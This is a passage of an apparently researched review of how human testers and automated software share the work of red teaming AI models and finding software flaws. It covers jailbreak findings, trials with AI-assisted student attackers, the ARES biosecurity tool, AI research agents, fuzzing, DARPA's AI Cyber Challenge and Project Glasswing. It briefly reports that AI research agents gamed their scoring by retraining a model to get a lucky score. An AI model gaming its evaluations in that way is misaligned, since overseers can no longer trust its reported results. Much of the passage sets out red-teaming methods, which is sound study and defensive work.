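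These are among the more serious findings in the card, because each jailbreak gets the model to help with a whole class of dangerous requests. Outside experts found them within hours, in safeguards that OpenAI had attacked with a great deal of computing power. This is a strong practical argument against relying on the company's automated search alone. It is weaker evidence that people are better at finding severe flaws, because the institute's testers knew far more about the safeguards than an ordinary attacker would and may have used software themselves. The safeguards also changed between rounds, and OpenAI doesn't report whether its own search had found any of the same jailbreaks.

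## Three trials of passing work between people and software

OpenAI hasn't published the same test with and without an exchange of findings between people and software, so its results can't show what each gains from the other. Three trials from 2026 varied what people or software received from the other and measured the difference. In one, students testing a shopping assistant received suggested attacks, verdicts and draft reports from software. In another, biosecurity experts received conversations that software had already begun. In the third, AI research agents received ideas written by people.

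### Attack ideas from software

For *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) recruited 71 students from one course at a US university, most of whom had never done red teaming. Each student tried to make a simulated shopping assistant fail, spending 12 minutes with help from AI and 12 minutes without. About half had help in the first session and half in the second, so practice and tiredness should have affected both conditions about equally.

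With help, students could describe an imaginary shopper, a product and the kind of failure to aim for, such as unsafe advice or invented facts. A program then offered three messages to send, each labelled with a strategy and a short reason. It might suggest that a worried shopper ask about replacing a relative's medicine with supplements. Students could send a suggestion, edit it, ask for more or write their own message. When they ended the conversation, one program looked for failures and another drafted a report. Park and colleagues call this arrangement Human-Agent Audit Collaboration.

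On average, students succeeded with 4.0% of their messages without help and 14.2% with it. Across all students, 11 of 248 messages succeeded without help and 51 of 310 with it. Thirty students did better with help, six did worse, and 35 never succeeded in either session. The number who found at least one failure rose from nine without help to 32 with it.

Using the suggestions was optional, and 21 students never did. Suggested messages succeeded 19.1% of the time, compared with 12.9% for messages that students wrote themselves during the assisted session, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The difference between those self-written messages and the ones from the unassisted session, which succeeded 4.4% of the time, was larger. Students may have learned from the suggestions, as some said they had, or the help may have changed how they judged the replies.

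With help, students also tried more attack strategies (an average of 3.3 each, compared with 2.5 without) and covered more kinds of product. But they sent a quarter more messages in the same 12 minutes, and the number of different strategies per message barely changed (0.76 with help, 0.72 without), so much of the extra variety may have come from working faster.

As a group, the 71 students tried every strategy and found every type of failure both with and without help, so help didn't widen the search. Without help, though, only two students claimed professional credentials to get around a restriction, and only two tried to extract private data. With help, at least four students tried each strategy.

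That makes little difference to a class of 71, but it could matter to a small team. If a company picked 10 of these students at random, the chance of including at least one of the two who tried a rare strategy would be 1 − (61 × 60)/(71 × 70), or 26%. If four had tried it, the chance would be 46%. Software suggestions may therefore be more useful to a company with a few testers than to the organiser of a public contest.

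Suggestions helped most when students had no plan. In a survey afterwards, 24 students said the suggestions led them to consider attacks they might not have imagined, while ten said their own messages were more creative or effective. Six described anchoring, where an early example narrows what a person tries next. One wrote that after using a few suggestions, "I started to write my own prompts that followed a similar style". Another said the suggestions were a helpful starting point when stuck, but "didn't really help me think more deeply" when the student already had a clear idea.

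These are impressions from a few students, and the strategy counts can't confirm them, because someone can switch strategies and still copy the style of a suggestion. The existing data could provide a better test. Half the students worked unassisted after seeing suggestions and half before, so researchers could check whether the first group's unassisted messages are more like the software's.

Anchoring could also affect a whole group. People with different backgrounds tend to notice different harms, and suggestions from a single source could make their searches more alike. Park and colleagues leave open whether this would happen with repeated use.

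In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) had 11 industry practitioners describe imaginary users, and software then used the descriptions to rewrite attack prompts. The rewrites encouraged practitioners to try directions they wouldn't have come up with themselves, even when they didn't follow the rewrites strictly. Practitioners were also more reluctant to push towards harmful content when they wrote the imaginary user as "I" than when they described somebody else. The way a tool asks for ideas may therefore affect how far testers are willing to take them.

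### Verdicts and draft reports

In the student trial, an attack counted as successful if the student concluded that it was. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 extracted that conclusion from the student's notes and final report, with instructions not to form its own view of the shopping assistant's reply. In the assisted session, however, software had drafted most of the text GPT-5.2 read. Of the 160 reports for which a draft was available, students submitted 150 without editing them.

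The higher success rate could therefore mean that students made better attacks, that they were more willing to call a reply a failure, or both. This matters especially for the messages that students wrote entirely themselves, which had a success rate about three times as high in the session where software also supplied verdicts. Park and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which session they came from.

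The detector flagged a failure after 275 of the 310 assisted messages (89%), but only 51 counted as successes, so students can't have adopted every verdict. Some students complained that the detector flagged harmless replies, and others said it caught problems they would have missed.

Park and colleagues' main evidence of over-acceptance is that the student's category of failure matched the detector's in 264 of the 275 flagged cases (96%). But at least 213 of those matches must come from attacks that didn't count as successes. Students may have recorded the failure they were trying to cause, whether or not it happened. If so, a match wouldn't mean that the student had accepted the detector's verdict, and the high agreement would be weaker evidence of over-acceptance.

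The unedited reports are better evidence that students relied on the software, but they are hard to reconcile with the success count. The detector left only 35 messages unflagged. If each report covered one message, at least 125 of the 160 reports concerned a flagged reply, and students submitted at least 115 of those exactly as drafted. That would suggest well over 100 successes, but the count was 51. Park and colleagues don't explain the difference. Help probably improved the students' results, but how much is uncertain until somebody regrades the conversations.

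Severity ratings have a similar problem, because they may reflect how alarming the detector made a conversation look more than the harm it could do. Students rated 133 assisted messages (43%) as high or critical, compared with 35 unassisted ones (14%). This difference may not mean that help led to worse flaws. There were only 51 successes with help and 11 without, so at least 82 of these assisted ratings and 24 of the unassisted ones went to attacks that failed. Students' ratings also matched the software's in 222 of the 275 flagged cases.

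The detector, the other helpers and the shopping assistant all ran on the same Gemini 2.5 model, so they may have shared blind spots, as in Dreadnode's test on Llama Scout. If so, a student who relied on the detector would miss the same errors it did.

The median report had 52 words with the software's help and 16 without, mostly because students kept the software's draft. The extra length didn't necessarily reflect more thought. One student felt more connected to the reports they wrote without help and said of the assisted session, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". A developer who received both reports would probably trust the longer one more, although its author may have examined the conversation less closely.

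### What practitioners needed before acting on a report

A finding passes between people again when it reaches whoever has to fix the system. Park and colleagues interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI systems at or with one e-commerce company. The practitioners looked through the students' records on a dashboard, which grouped the records by strategy, type of failure and product. The dashboard included attempts that had not made the system fail, so the practitioners could compare the number of failures with the number of tests.

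They agreed on the need for an overview but not on what to do next. One started with the most common failures and asked whether the model was at fault or the product lacked a filter. Another put privacy, fairness and policy failures first, because the company's Responsible AI team would escalate these even if they were rare. A third put severity ahead of frequency. The same report could be urgent for one team and routine for another, so a single software ranking wouldn't suit them all.

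Practitioners also wanted to replay a successful attack under the same conditions after a repair. This would require the whole conversation and the reason it counted as a failure, which is more than a four-sentence draft can hold. With the full record, a student's discovery can become a repeatable test, much like those Anthropic builds from its experts' findings.

They also wanted to test the testing software. They asked when someone had last updated its strategies, whether these reflected current attacks, and why it had proposed a particular message. One worried that generated attacks "converge upon averages". Another said her team's job was now to manage red-teaming agents, not necessarily to do the red teaming.

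Park and colleagues recommend recording which parts of a finding software produced, what the tester changed, and which version of each program was running. Otherwise a company could misread its progress. If it switched to a more lenient detector between two tests, the number of recorded failures would fall even if the shopping assistant hadn't changed.

### Conversations that experts can take over

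A tester given a suggested attack still has to conduct the conversation, whereas ARES, the Faculty tool mentioned earlier, hands over conversations that are already under way. An expert names a topic, and the tool writes a batch of opening questions. A language model then plays a red teamer and talks to the model under test. ARES scores each conversation on qualities such as accuracy, detail, willingness to help and scale of harm, and bases the next batch on the openings that led to high scores. The expert can sort the conversations by score and choose one to take over.

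The seven experts in Faculty's trial came from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that had helped develop the tool, ARES. Each expert used ARES in one session and an ordinary chat window in another, with the order varied between experts. The targets were the open-weight models Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 32B.

The experts used ARES to generate hundreds of conversations, 40 in each run. With the chat window, they had a median of five conversations per session, though some were long, with up to 50 messages. Risk scores were generally higher with ARES, but not all of the increases were statistically significant. The most consistent increase was in the models' willingness to help with something hazardous, which rose significantly for both.

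More conversations could produce that result even if ARES's questions were no better than a person's. Suppose a model helps with something hazardous in 5% of conversations. Someone who holds five conversations has a 23% chance of seeing it at least once, while someone who looks through 40 has an 87% chance. Seeing more failures is useful, because a failure that nobody sees can't be fixed, but it wouldn't show that the feedback loop or the expert's ability to take over had helped. Faculty itself says it is unresolved whether feeding back high-scoring openings improves the search.

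A model's willingness to help also doesn't show how severe a finding is, because an eager model can still give useless advice. Several experts reported that ARES brought out more detailed and actionable replies, which would be more worrying, but Faculty doesn't report that scores for these qualities rose as consistently as scores for willingness.

Because only seven people took part, the increases that weren't significant are weak evidence either way. Faculty doesn't name its test, but under a simple sign test, which counts only whether each person's score went up or down, all seven scores would have to change in the same direction to reach the usual 5% threshold. Faculty also doesn't say whether the experts or the tool's automated rater gave the scores, and it warns that the setup could have raised them.

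The experts found the tool's reasoning and citations helpful, but its automated scores didn't match human judgement closely enough. This matters because the scores help determine which conversations an expert reads. At three minutes each, reading 200 conversations would take 10 hours, and Faculty says experts sometimes get only 10 hours to explore an entire area of misuse. They would have to skip most of the conversations, so a person might never see a dangerous reply that got a low score.

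Manual work remained better for questions that required creativity or fine technical judgement. In principle, an expert could combine the two methods by using ARES to find a promising conversation and then continuing it by hand. But Faculty doesn't report how often the experts did this or what they found. The trial therefore compares a tool that includes a handoff with one that doesn't, and most of the difference could come from what ARES does before the handoff.

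Faculty has an interest in a good result because it developed the tool, ran the trial and now offers ARES to other organisations. The AI Safety Fund funded its project. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support this fund together with several philanthropic donors, and SecureBio received a separate grant from it. These connections are a reason for testers who had no part in building the tool to repeat the trial, though they don't make the findings wrong. The repeat should preferably use models with stronger safeguards, since Faculty hasn't yet shown that the approach works on them.

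### Human ideas for AI researchers

When people go first, they give software a starting idea. The most careful test of whether such an idea helps comes from work on repairing models. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a 2026 report from Anthropic's Fellows Program, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to fix known failures such as deception and compliance with jailbreaks. Public benchmarks already measured these failures, and the agents weren't looking for new ones, so the result applies to red teaming only by analogy.

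The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked in teams of five. Each one read a survey of earlier research, proposed a way of training a small open-weight model, trained it for about 30 minutes and received a score. It then tried something else, for up to 48 hours. If a model scored *b* on a benchmark before training and *s* afterwards, the agent had closed this share of the gap to a perfect score:

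(*s* − *b*)/(1 − *b*).

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so an agent that made no progress on any one of them scored zero.

The human ideas came from 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They produced 30 ideas covering seven failures, and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. An agent that received an idea had to implement it faithfully, then improve it. It could also add other methods, and could drop the idea if something else clearly worked better.

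Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 that didn't, and the two groups reached similar scores. The researchers cost $150 an hour, so an idea that took the full eight hours cost $1,200. An hour of an agent's work cost about $4, not counting the computing power used for training.

One likely reason is that the agents already had most of what the researchers could offer. Runs with and without a human idea started with the same kind of literature survey. For deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method used the same basic mechanism, training the model to stick to its own honest answer when someone pressed it to change. A seed can only help if it contains something the software wouldn't soon have found by itself. The search on GPT-OSS-20B described earlier, which found fewer flaws without its seeds, may have had more to gain because it started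 from a collection of known attacks.

The agents' best methods also scored higher than the best human idea for all seven failures. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic therefore treats the comparison mainly as support for a workflow in which Claude first finds promising methods and people then refine them.

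### One shared idea, five different ideas or a vague direction

Giving every agent in a team the same idea might narrow the search, so Chen and colleagues also tried giving each agent a different one. They ran three kinds of team on jailbreaks, seven times each: teams with no human idea, teams whose five agents shared one idea, and teams whose five agents each had a different idea. The teams with no human idea finished highest on average, though the differences were small enough to be chance.

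Different ideas made the search more varied at first. Chen and colleagues sorted the methods into eight families and measured variety by entropy, where *H* bits is equivalent to using 2^*H* families equally often. Teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits (about 3.7 families), while those with a shared idea started at 1.5 bits (about 2.8). The advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, all the teams had fallen to around 0.4 bits, or little more than one family.

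An earlier project in the same programme had suggested the opposite. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents try to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. The agents progressed faster and got a better final result when each was given a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the training data. The directions also kept them from converging on a few approaches. Agents with directions closed 97% of the gap between the weak model and the best the strong one could do. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without directions made much less progress but still did almost three times as well as two human researchers, who had closed 23%.

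The disagreement may be partly due to how specific the guidance was. A vague direction keeps agents from all trying the same thing while leaving them free to work out a method, whereas a detailed proposal can commit them to a method that fails. In development runs, Wen and colleagues got much worse results when they prepared a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and also when they made the agents follow a fixed sequence of steps. Claude wrote the ideas in that pool, however, so the first result isn't evidence about ideas written by people.

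The two projects also differed in task, team size and model. Wen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 for their agents, an older model that may have needed more guidance, and ran only one team in each condition, compared with seven in the jailbreak experiment. Because of these differences, it is too early to conclude that vague directions help and detailed ones don't. Giving the same agents both kinds of directions on the same task could settle this.

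People's choice of what to measure affected the results much more than their ideas did. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on another. On a third, it left the model worse than before training. Gains from tests with single jailbreak benchmarks also barely carried over. The list of goals and the grading rules play a similar role in red teaming, and a mistake in either can misdirect software however good its starting idea is.

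Chen and colleagues also point out that the agents have no target when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Human findings would seem most valuable to software in these cases, because they could reveal a kind of failure that nobody had thought to measure. The experiment couldn't test this, since people had already identified and defined every failure in it.

### How easily the receiver can check what arrives

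The handoffs in these trials differ in how much work it takes to check them. A student could test a suggested attack by sending it and reading the reply, so a bad suggestion wasted a minute or so. An expert who took over a conversation in ARES had to read it first, and so had a chance to notice where it had gone wrong. A research agent could try a human idea on a model and see whether the score rose. Even that check wasn't fully reliable. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by agents that retrained the same model in the hope of a lucky score.

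Verdicts are harder to check. A student had to read and judge the reply to find out whether the detector was right, which is the work the detector was supposed to save. Accepting the verdict took almost no effort. Park and colleagues draw a similar distinction between help that gives people material to think with and help that does the thinking for them. This distinction fits the students' behaviour, since more than a quarter ignored the suggested attacks altogether but almost nobody edited a draft report.

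Checking ideas protects people from bad ones, but it doesn't prevent anchoring. A student can test a suggestion, find that it works and write five more like it without thinking of a different approach that might work better.

To reduce anchoring, testers could start alone and ask for suggestions only when they are stuck, which is when the students found them most useful. To reduce over-acceptance, testers could record their own verdict before they see the software's, and a second person could review the cases where the two disagree. This would take more time, and none of the three trials tested it. Security teams that combine people with AI agents also have to decide how much to delegate.

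Park and colleagues gave students suggestions, verdicts and draft reports all at once, so nobody can tell which kind of help raised the success rate. A repeat of the trial could switch each kind on or off independently, giving eight combinations. If experts then graded every conversation without knowing what help the student had received, the results would show whether the software had improved the attacks or only the students' opinion of them.

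## Fuzzing: people guide the search and check its results

Software testers were passing work between people and automated search long before anyone red teamed a language model. One of their main methods is fuzzing, which dates from the early 1990s and involves feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. A crash often means that the program has read or written memory it shouldn't have, which an attacker may be able to exploit. Because crashes are easy to recognise, researchers can measure what human help adds to fuzzing without relying on anyone's judgement.

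### How a fuzzer searches and where it stalls

Suppose a tester wants to fuzz a program that opens image files. The tester first adds code that records every jump the program makes from one block of code to another, and supplies a few sample images as seeds. The fuzzer picks a seed, changes some of its bytes and runs the program on the result. If the program makes a jump that no earlier input caused, the fuzzer keeps the altered image as a new seed, so that later changes can build on it. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the image for somebody to examine. It discards all other altered images and repeats the process, often millions of times.

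This is coverage-guided fuzzing, the method behind the widely used tool AFL (American Fuzzy Lop). Coverage here means the share of the program's code that the tests have run, a more exact meaning than it has in AI red teaming. The loop resembles the one used in automated jailbreaking, but it rewards new behaviour instead of progress towards a particular attack.

Now suppose the program reads four bytes of the file and stops unless they equal one specific 32-bit number. A random try passes about once in 4.3 billion (2^32), so at 1,000 tries a second, getting past the check would take about 50 days on average. Coverage doesn't help, because a file with three of the four bytes right causes the same jumps as a file with none right, and the fuzzer discards both. If the program checked one byte at a time, each correct byte would count as progress, and a fuzzer that changed only the relevant byte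 would need about 256 tries for each, or roughly 1,000 in all. A person reading the code can see the number and put it in a sample file immediately.

Software can get past this check too. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, works out what conditions the program places on it and solves for a value that meets them. *Human in the Loop for Fuzz Testing* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists harder cases, such as inputs whose parts must be consistent with one another, and flaws that appear only after a particular series of steps. The paper reviews 44 studies in which people watched or steered the search. In most fuzzing, though, experts only set up the search and triage the results.

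*Rise of the HaCRS* (Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues, 2017) gives the discovery of the Stagefright flaws in Android's media library as an example of that usual pattern. An analyst gave AFL its seeds, collected the flaws it found, fixed them and ran it again so that later runs could find deeper flaws.

### People who help when the fuzzer is stuck

Shoshitaishvili and colleagues wanted software to run the whole search and call on people only when it stalled. They built their system, HaCRS, on Mechanical Phish, which had competed without human help in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge.

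When HaCRS needed help, it sent a person a short description of the program, logs of earlier inputs and outputs, and suggested changes. It also listed messages the program could print but hadn't printed yet. The person's task was to make the program do something new. HaCRS passed the resulting input to the fuzzer, which altered it further, and a person could then start from one of the altered versions.

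Just over 300 people took part through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and they needed no knowledge of computing. Five computer science students also helped. The targets were 85 programs from the Cyber Grand Challenge. Each had at least one flaw, and people could operate it by typing text.

| Method | Programs crashed | Median code coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts alone | 0 | 47.2% |
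| Non-experts and students | 1 | 47.2% |
| Fuzzer alone | 28 | 42.9% |
| Fuzzer and symbolic execution | 36 | 44.9% |
| Fuzzer and people | 48 | 52.4% |
| Fuzzer, symbolic execution and people | 56 | 53.5% |

Human help let the fuzzer crash 20 more programs, and symbolic execution let it crash eight more. Each gain was the same with or without the other, which suggests that the two mostly helped with different programs. Six programs, including a compression tool, required technical knowledge but had little meaning for a person to grasp. On these, people added no crashes, while symbolic execution raised the number of crashes from one to three.

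The non-experts reached more of the code than the fuzzer did. In a program for ordering pizza, where the user had to choose a crust, then cheese, then toppings, people reached 52% of the code and the automated methods reached 19%. But the non-experts crashed nothing by themselves, because they typed inputs that made sense, and a crash usually requires nonsensical input. In a calculator, people entered proper equations, and AFL then crashed the program by taking one of those equations and adding a symbol that nobody had tried.

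The main experiment doesn't show whether people should come before or after the fuzzer, because nobody gave the fuzzer the same human inputs at the start. In two small follow-up tests, on the calculator and a program that stored song lyrics, the researchers ran AFL for an hour starting from human inputs and for an hour starting from software-generated inputs. AFL found the flaw in both programs with the human inputs and in neither with the generated ones. But the researchers picked these two programs because the human inputs already looked promising.

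The baseline was also weak in one respect, because without human help Mechanical Phish started its fuzzer from a single seed, the word "fuzz", whereas a professional would normally supply realistic samples. Any set of sensible seeds might therefore have produced some of the 20 extra crashes. Still, the help was cheap. The researchers spent about $2,000 on Mechanical Turk across all their experiments, which is at most about $100 per extra program crashed, not counting their own time.

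Much of the work of helping a fuzzer is finding out where its search is stuck. *InsightQL* (Gao, Borovica-Gajic and colleagues, 2025) describes this analysis as still labour-intensive and offers a searchable database of the program's code to speed it up. HaCRS avoided the analysis by having non-experts try to trigger any new behaviour in the program, which they could do without knowing what had stopped the fuzzer.

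### Telling the fuzzer what counts as progress

IJON, which researchers at Ruhr University Bochum introduced in 2020, requires more skill from the person helping but less typing. An analyst reads the program's code and adds an annotation, usually one line, to specify what else the fuzzer should treat as progress. The analyst doesn't have to know which input would work.

In a maze game, for example, the same few lines of code run wherever the player moves, so an ordinary fuzzer soon reaches all the coverage it can and then discards inputs that take the player somewhere new. With IJON, the analyst can mark the player's two coordinates as important. Every new position then counts as new coverage, and the fuzzer keeps the input that reached it.

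*SandPuppy*, by Paliath, Trickel and colleagues, reports results for 32 levels of Super Mario Bros., where the fuzzer had to find button presses that would take Mario to the end. Each fuzzer had three runs per level. Plain AFL solved four levels at least once, succeeding in 5 of 96 runs, while IJON solved 28 levels at least once, succeeding in 82 of 96. One of the levels that IJON missed was impossible because a spring that Mario needed was disabled in the researchers' version of the game.

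AFL ran for up to 200 hours, but Paliath and colleagues give no times for IJON, whose results seem to come from the original study. This may make the comparison slightly uneven, though it would hardly explain so large a gap. Playing a video game is also very different from finding a security flaw, but IJON's developers also used it to find new flaws in real software and to solve many Cyber Grand Challenge programs on which earlier automated and human-guided methods had failed.

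The analyst supplies the annotation before a run, often after an ordinary run has stalled. *IJON SPACE EXPLORER*, RUB-SysSec's code page for the tool, recommends running IJON alongside several ordinary fuzzers. Once IJON gets past the obstacle, the other fuzzers take the successful input and continue from there, without the many intermediate inputs that led to it.

Paliath and colleagues then automated the analyst's part. Their tool, SandPuppy, records how a program's variables change during a trial run and selects those likely to be worth tracking. It found every variable that IJON's experts had marked in the programs the team compared, and solved 30 of the 32 Mario levels. On PcapPlusPlus, a library for handling network traffic, it found 10 of 11 previously unknown flaws, while four conventional fuzzers found 9, 6, 4 and 3. Its lead over the best conventional fuzzer was much smaller there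 than in the game.

Software can now often supply both kinds of human help. The experiments are still good evidence that outside help restarts a stalled search, but weaker evidence that the help has to come from a person.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: no people during the search

DARPA tested full automation on a larger scale in its AI Cyber Challenge, whose final took place in August 2025. In the final, systems built by seven of the original 42 teams looked for flaws in real open-source software and wrote patches for them. Each system ran for about 143 hours, with budgets of $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language-model use, and the teams could not intervene. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed the systems' code and the contest's records.

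Language models took over much of what people had done in the earlier experiments. Six of the seven systems had a model write seeds, and four had it write inputs to get past a point where coverage had stalled. Shellphish, the team that had built Mechanical Phish, used a model to annotate programs in its new system. Five systems gave the fuzzer a model's attempted attacks as seeds, including attacks that had failed, because a few random changes might make those work. Three also gave the fuzzer's coverage results to the model to guide its next attempt.

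People had still done a good deal of work beforehand. All the scored projects came with harnesses, small programs that feed a fuzzer's inputs into the code under test. Five teams also brought collections of old seeds.

The organisers had planted most of the flaws, so they knew how many of those there were to find. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* reports that the systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. Zhang and colleagues count 63 planted flaws, so the systems found 86% and patched 68%. The announcement slides, DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, use a total of 70, which gives 77% and 61%. Using the total of 63, DARPA reports a large improvement on the semifinal a year earlier, when systems found 37% and patched 25%. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, one of which the software's maintainers discovered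 independently.

Many of the planted flaws could be found without a language model. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer three times on each flaw, for up to six hours, and it found 34 of the 63. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, where inputs often have to follow stricter rules. The researchers made the task easier by specifying which harness could reach each flaw. Even so, the fuzzer missed at least 20 of the 54 flaws that the systems found.

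The contest penalised false reports, but Zhang and colleagues give only the penalties, not the number of errors. On a given challenge, a system whose submissions were 90% accurate lost almost none of its score, while one with 40% accuracy lost 13%. Theori, a security company, lost 16.3 points to these penalties and dropped from second place to third. The three teams with the largest penalties were also the three that sometimes submitted a patch without first producing an input that triggered the flaw. With so few teams, that could be a coincidence, but a patch is harder to check before submission without such an input.

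DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per successful task. A task could be a triggering input, a patch, a verdict on somebody else's bug report or a bundle of these, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw. Total spending was $359,000 for 72 different flaws, or about $5,000 each. That includes the work on patches but not the two years the teams spent building their systems. No human experts searched the same projects for comparison, so the contest doesn't show whether people would have found more serious flaws or found them more cheaply.

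The ban on intervention also had a drawback, because the systems that finished second and third both stopped working long before the end, and a person could perhaps have restarted them. After the final, DARPA offered the teams further prizes for using their systems on important software and working with its maintainers. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects by March 2026.

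### How many machine-found flaws are real

By 2026 a language model could do most of a search by itself, and people's main job had become checking the results. In April, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, in which it and about 50 partners used its model Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model, unlike a fuzzer, reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, and runs the program to test the guess. A second copy of the model then judges whether the reported flaw is real and interesting. Human experts check the most severe findings before Anthropic sends them to maintainers.

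Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives these figures for its scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, as of 22 May:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported by the model | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6% of those checked) |
| Confirmed as real and high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those checked) |

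The first row counts candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crashes or suspected flaws before triage. Six outside security firms did most of the checking, so the 90.6% is more credible than a model's verdict on its own work, but it covers only findings the model considered serious.

Other users had different experiences. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that about 30% of findings were false at Palo Alto Networks, a security company that used Mythos Preview and two other models. The rate fell after the company gave the models more information about its products. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs and thought the false-positive rate was lower than human testers'.

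The curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, gained the least. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received five findings and confirmed one as a low-severity security flaw. Three others were false, and one was an ordinary bug.

The model may have been no less careful when it had one success in five than when it had 90.6%, because the rate also depends on how many flaws are left to find. Suppose a scan produces four false alarms on any large project. If the project has 40 real flaws for it to find, 91% of its reports will be real. If earlier tools have already removed all but one, only 20% will be. Curl is among the most heavily checked programs, and its developers had already used several AI scanners. Stenberg thought there were few false positives.

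The curl result is also relevant to how much Mythos Preview improved on earlier models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found it unclear whether the model was much better at finding flaws on a fixed budget. Partners reported many more flaws after it arrived, but they were also spending much more on the search. Epoch AI was more confident that the model produced fewer false alarms and ranked flaws better by severity. It produced fewer false alarms partly because it can often write a working exploit, which shows that the flaw is real. When people's time is scarce, fewer false alarms and better ranking could matter as much as finding more flaws.

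### How far people and the model agreed on severity

In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that experts hired by Anthropic had reviewed 198 of the model's reports. The experts chose exactly the same severity level as the model in 89% of cases, and a level within one step of it in 98%.

The larger set of results from May was less favourable. The model had rated all 1,752 findings high or critical. Of the 1,587 that were real flaws, people agreed that 1,094 (69%) were high or critical, so exact agreement can't have been higher than 69%. Agreement to within one level may still have been very good, but the difference between high and medium can decide whether a maintainer stops other work to fix a flaw.

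Maintainers rated the flaws lower still. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public list of flaws it had reported. Among the flaws with ratings from both the model and the maintainers, 91.5% were high or critical in the model's ratings and 51.3% in the maintainers'. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data for ranking software flaws, but the ratings come from Anthropic's list.

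Maintainers know how people use their software, including whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. They may also have reason to play down a flaw that makes their work look bad. The hired experts may have leaned towards the model's rating if they saw it first, much as students accepted software's draft reports. Having both groups rate the same flaws without seeing the model's rating would show how much of the gap comes from the model. XBOW, a company that tests security with AI, told Axios that Mythos Preview sometimes overstated the practical significance of its findings, which supports the maintainers' view.

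Anthropic's method of selection also makes the model look biased toward rating flaws too high. People mostly checked findings that the model had rated high or critical, so they could catch ratings that were too high but seldom ones that were too low. Nearly 17,000 of the findings in May were rated below high. Checking a random few hundred of these would show whether any were serious.

### Where the findings pile up

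By May, Anthropic said the bottleneck was people's capacity to triage, report and patch flaws. It had told maintainers about an estimated 530 high or critical flaws, of which they had patched 75, and it was preparing to report another 827 that reviewers had confirmed. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Others preferred to receive findings immediately and do the checking themselves, so Anthropic had sent out 1,129 unchecked reports.

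Garrity found that fewer than 10% of the 26,153 findings had reached a maintainer by September. The list had more withdrawn reports (245) than fixed flaws (202), which made him doubt Anthropic's figure for true positives, by then 91.4%. But the withdrawals were only 9% of the 2,736 entries, so they don't contradict that figure by themselves. Most reports were still open, so the final share of withdrawals could be higher.

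Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 flaws reported to 680 projects and 629 known patches as of 2 November. The patched share was 12%, up from 6% in May. The count misses patches that maintainers don't announce, and maintainers have had little time to fix recently reported flaws.

A long queue also wastes some of the search. Garrity counted 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. While the queue is long, running the search for longer mostly adds to it. Carlini and colleagues wrote in April that Anthropic might eventually have to relax its rules on human review. This would move reports out of Anthropic's queue faster but leave maintainers with more of the checking.

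### A crash is easier to check than an answer

The figures above come from a field where checking is unusually easy. Testers can catch memory errors with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops the program and reports the faulty access. Carlini and colleagues say it separates real errors from invented ones perfectly. An earlier Claude model reported 112 such flaws in Firefox, and all were real. An input that crashes a program will usually crash it again, so whoever receives it can check the claim in seconds.

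A harmful answer from a chatbot has no such signal. A person often has to judge whether the answer is harmful, and the same prompt may produce a harmless one next time. A search that runs for days without people, as in DARPA's contest, could therefore collect thousands of grading errors. Tests of AI agents are closer to fuzzing when a program can check whether the agent sent an email or deleted a file.

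AI red teams also lack a good equivalent of code coverage. A fuzzer can record when an input reaches a new line of code, and the analyst can see which lines haven't been reached. Nobody has a complete list of the ways a language model might behave, so a red team can't tell as easily when its search has stalled or where a person should step in.

Not all software flaws cause crashes, however. If a website shows one customer another customer's invoices, the program may be running exactly as its developers wrote it. A tester has to know who should be able to see the invoices before calling this a flaw. Recognizing many attacks on live networks takes the same kind of knowledge.

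## Penetration testing: professionals, AI agents and mixed teams

Penetration testing is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system as an attacker would. A client might give the tester one internet address and a list of the machines in scope. The tester finds out what is running there, looks for a way in, uses each success to reach further machines, and reports what an attacker could have done. Unlike a fuzzer, which works on one program, a penetration tester has to choose among many targets and decide when the evidence for a flaw is good enough to report.

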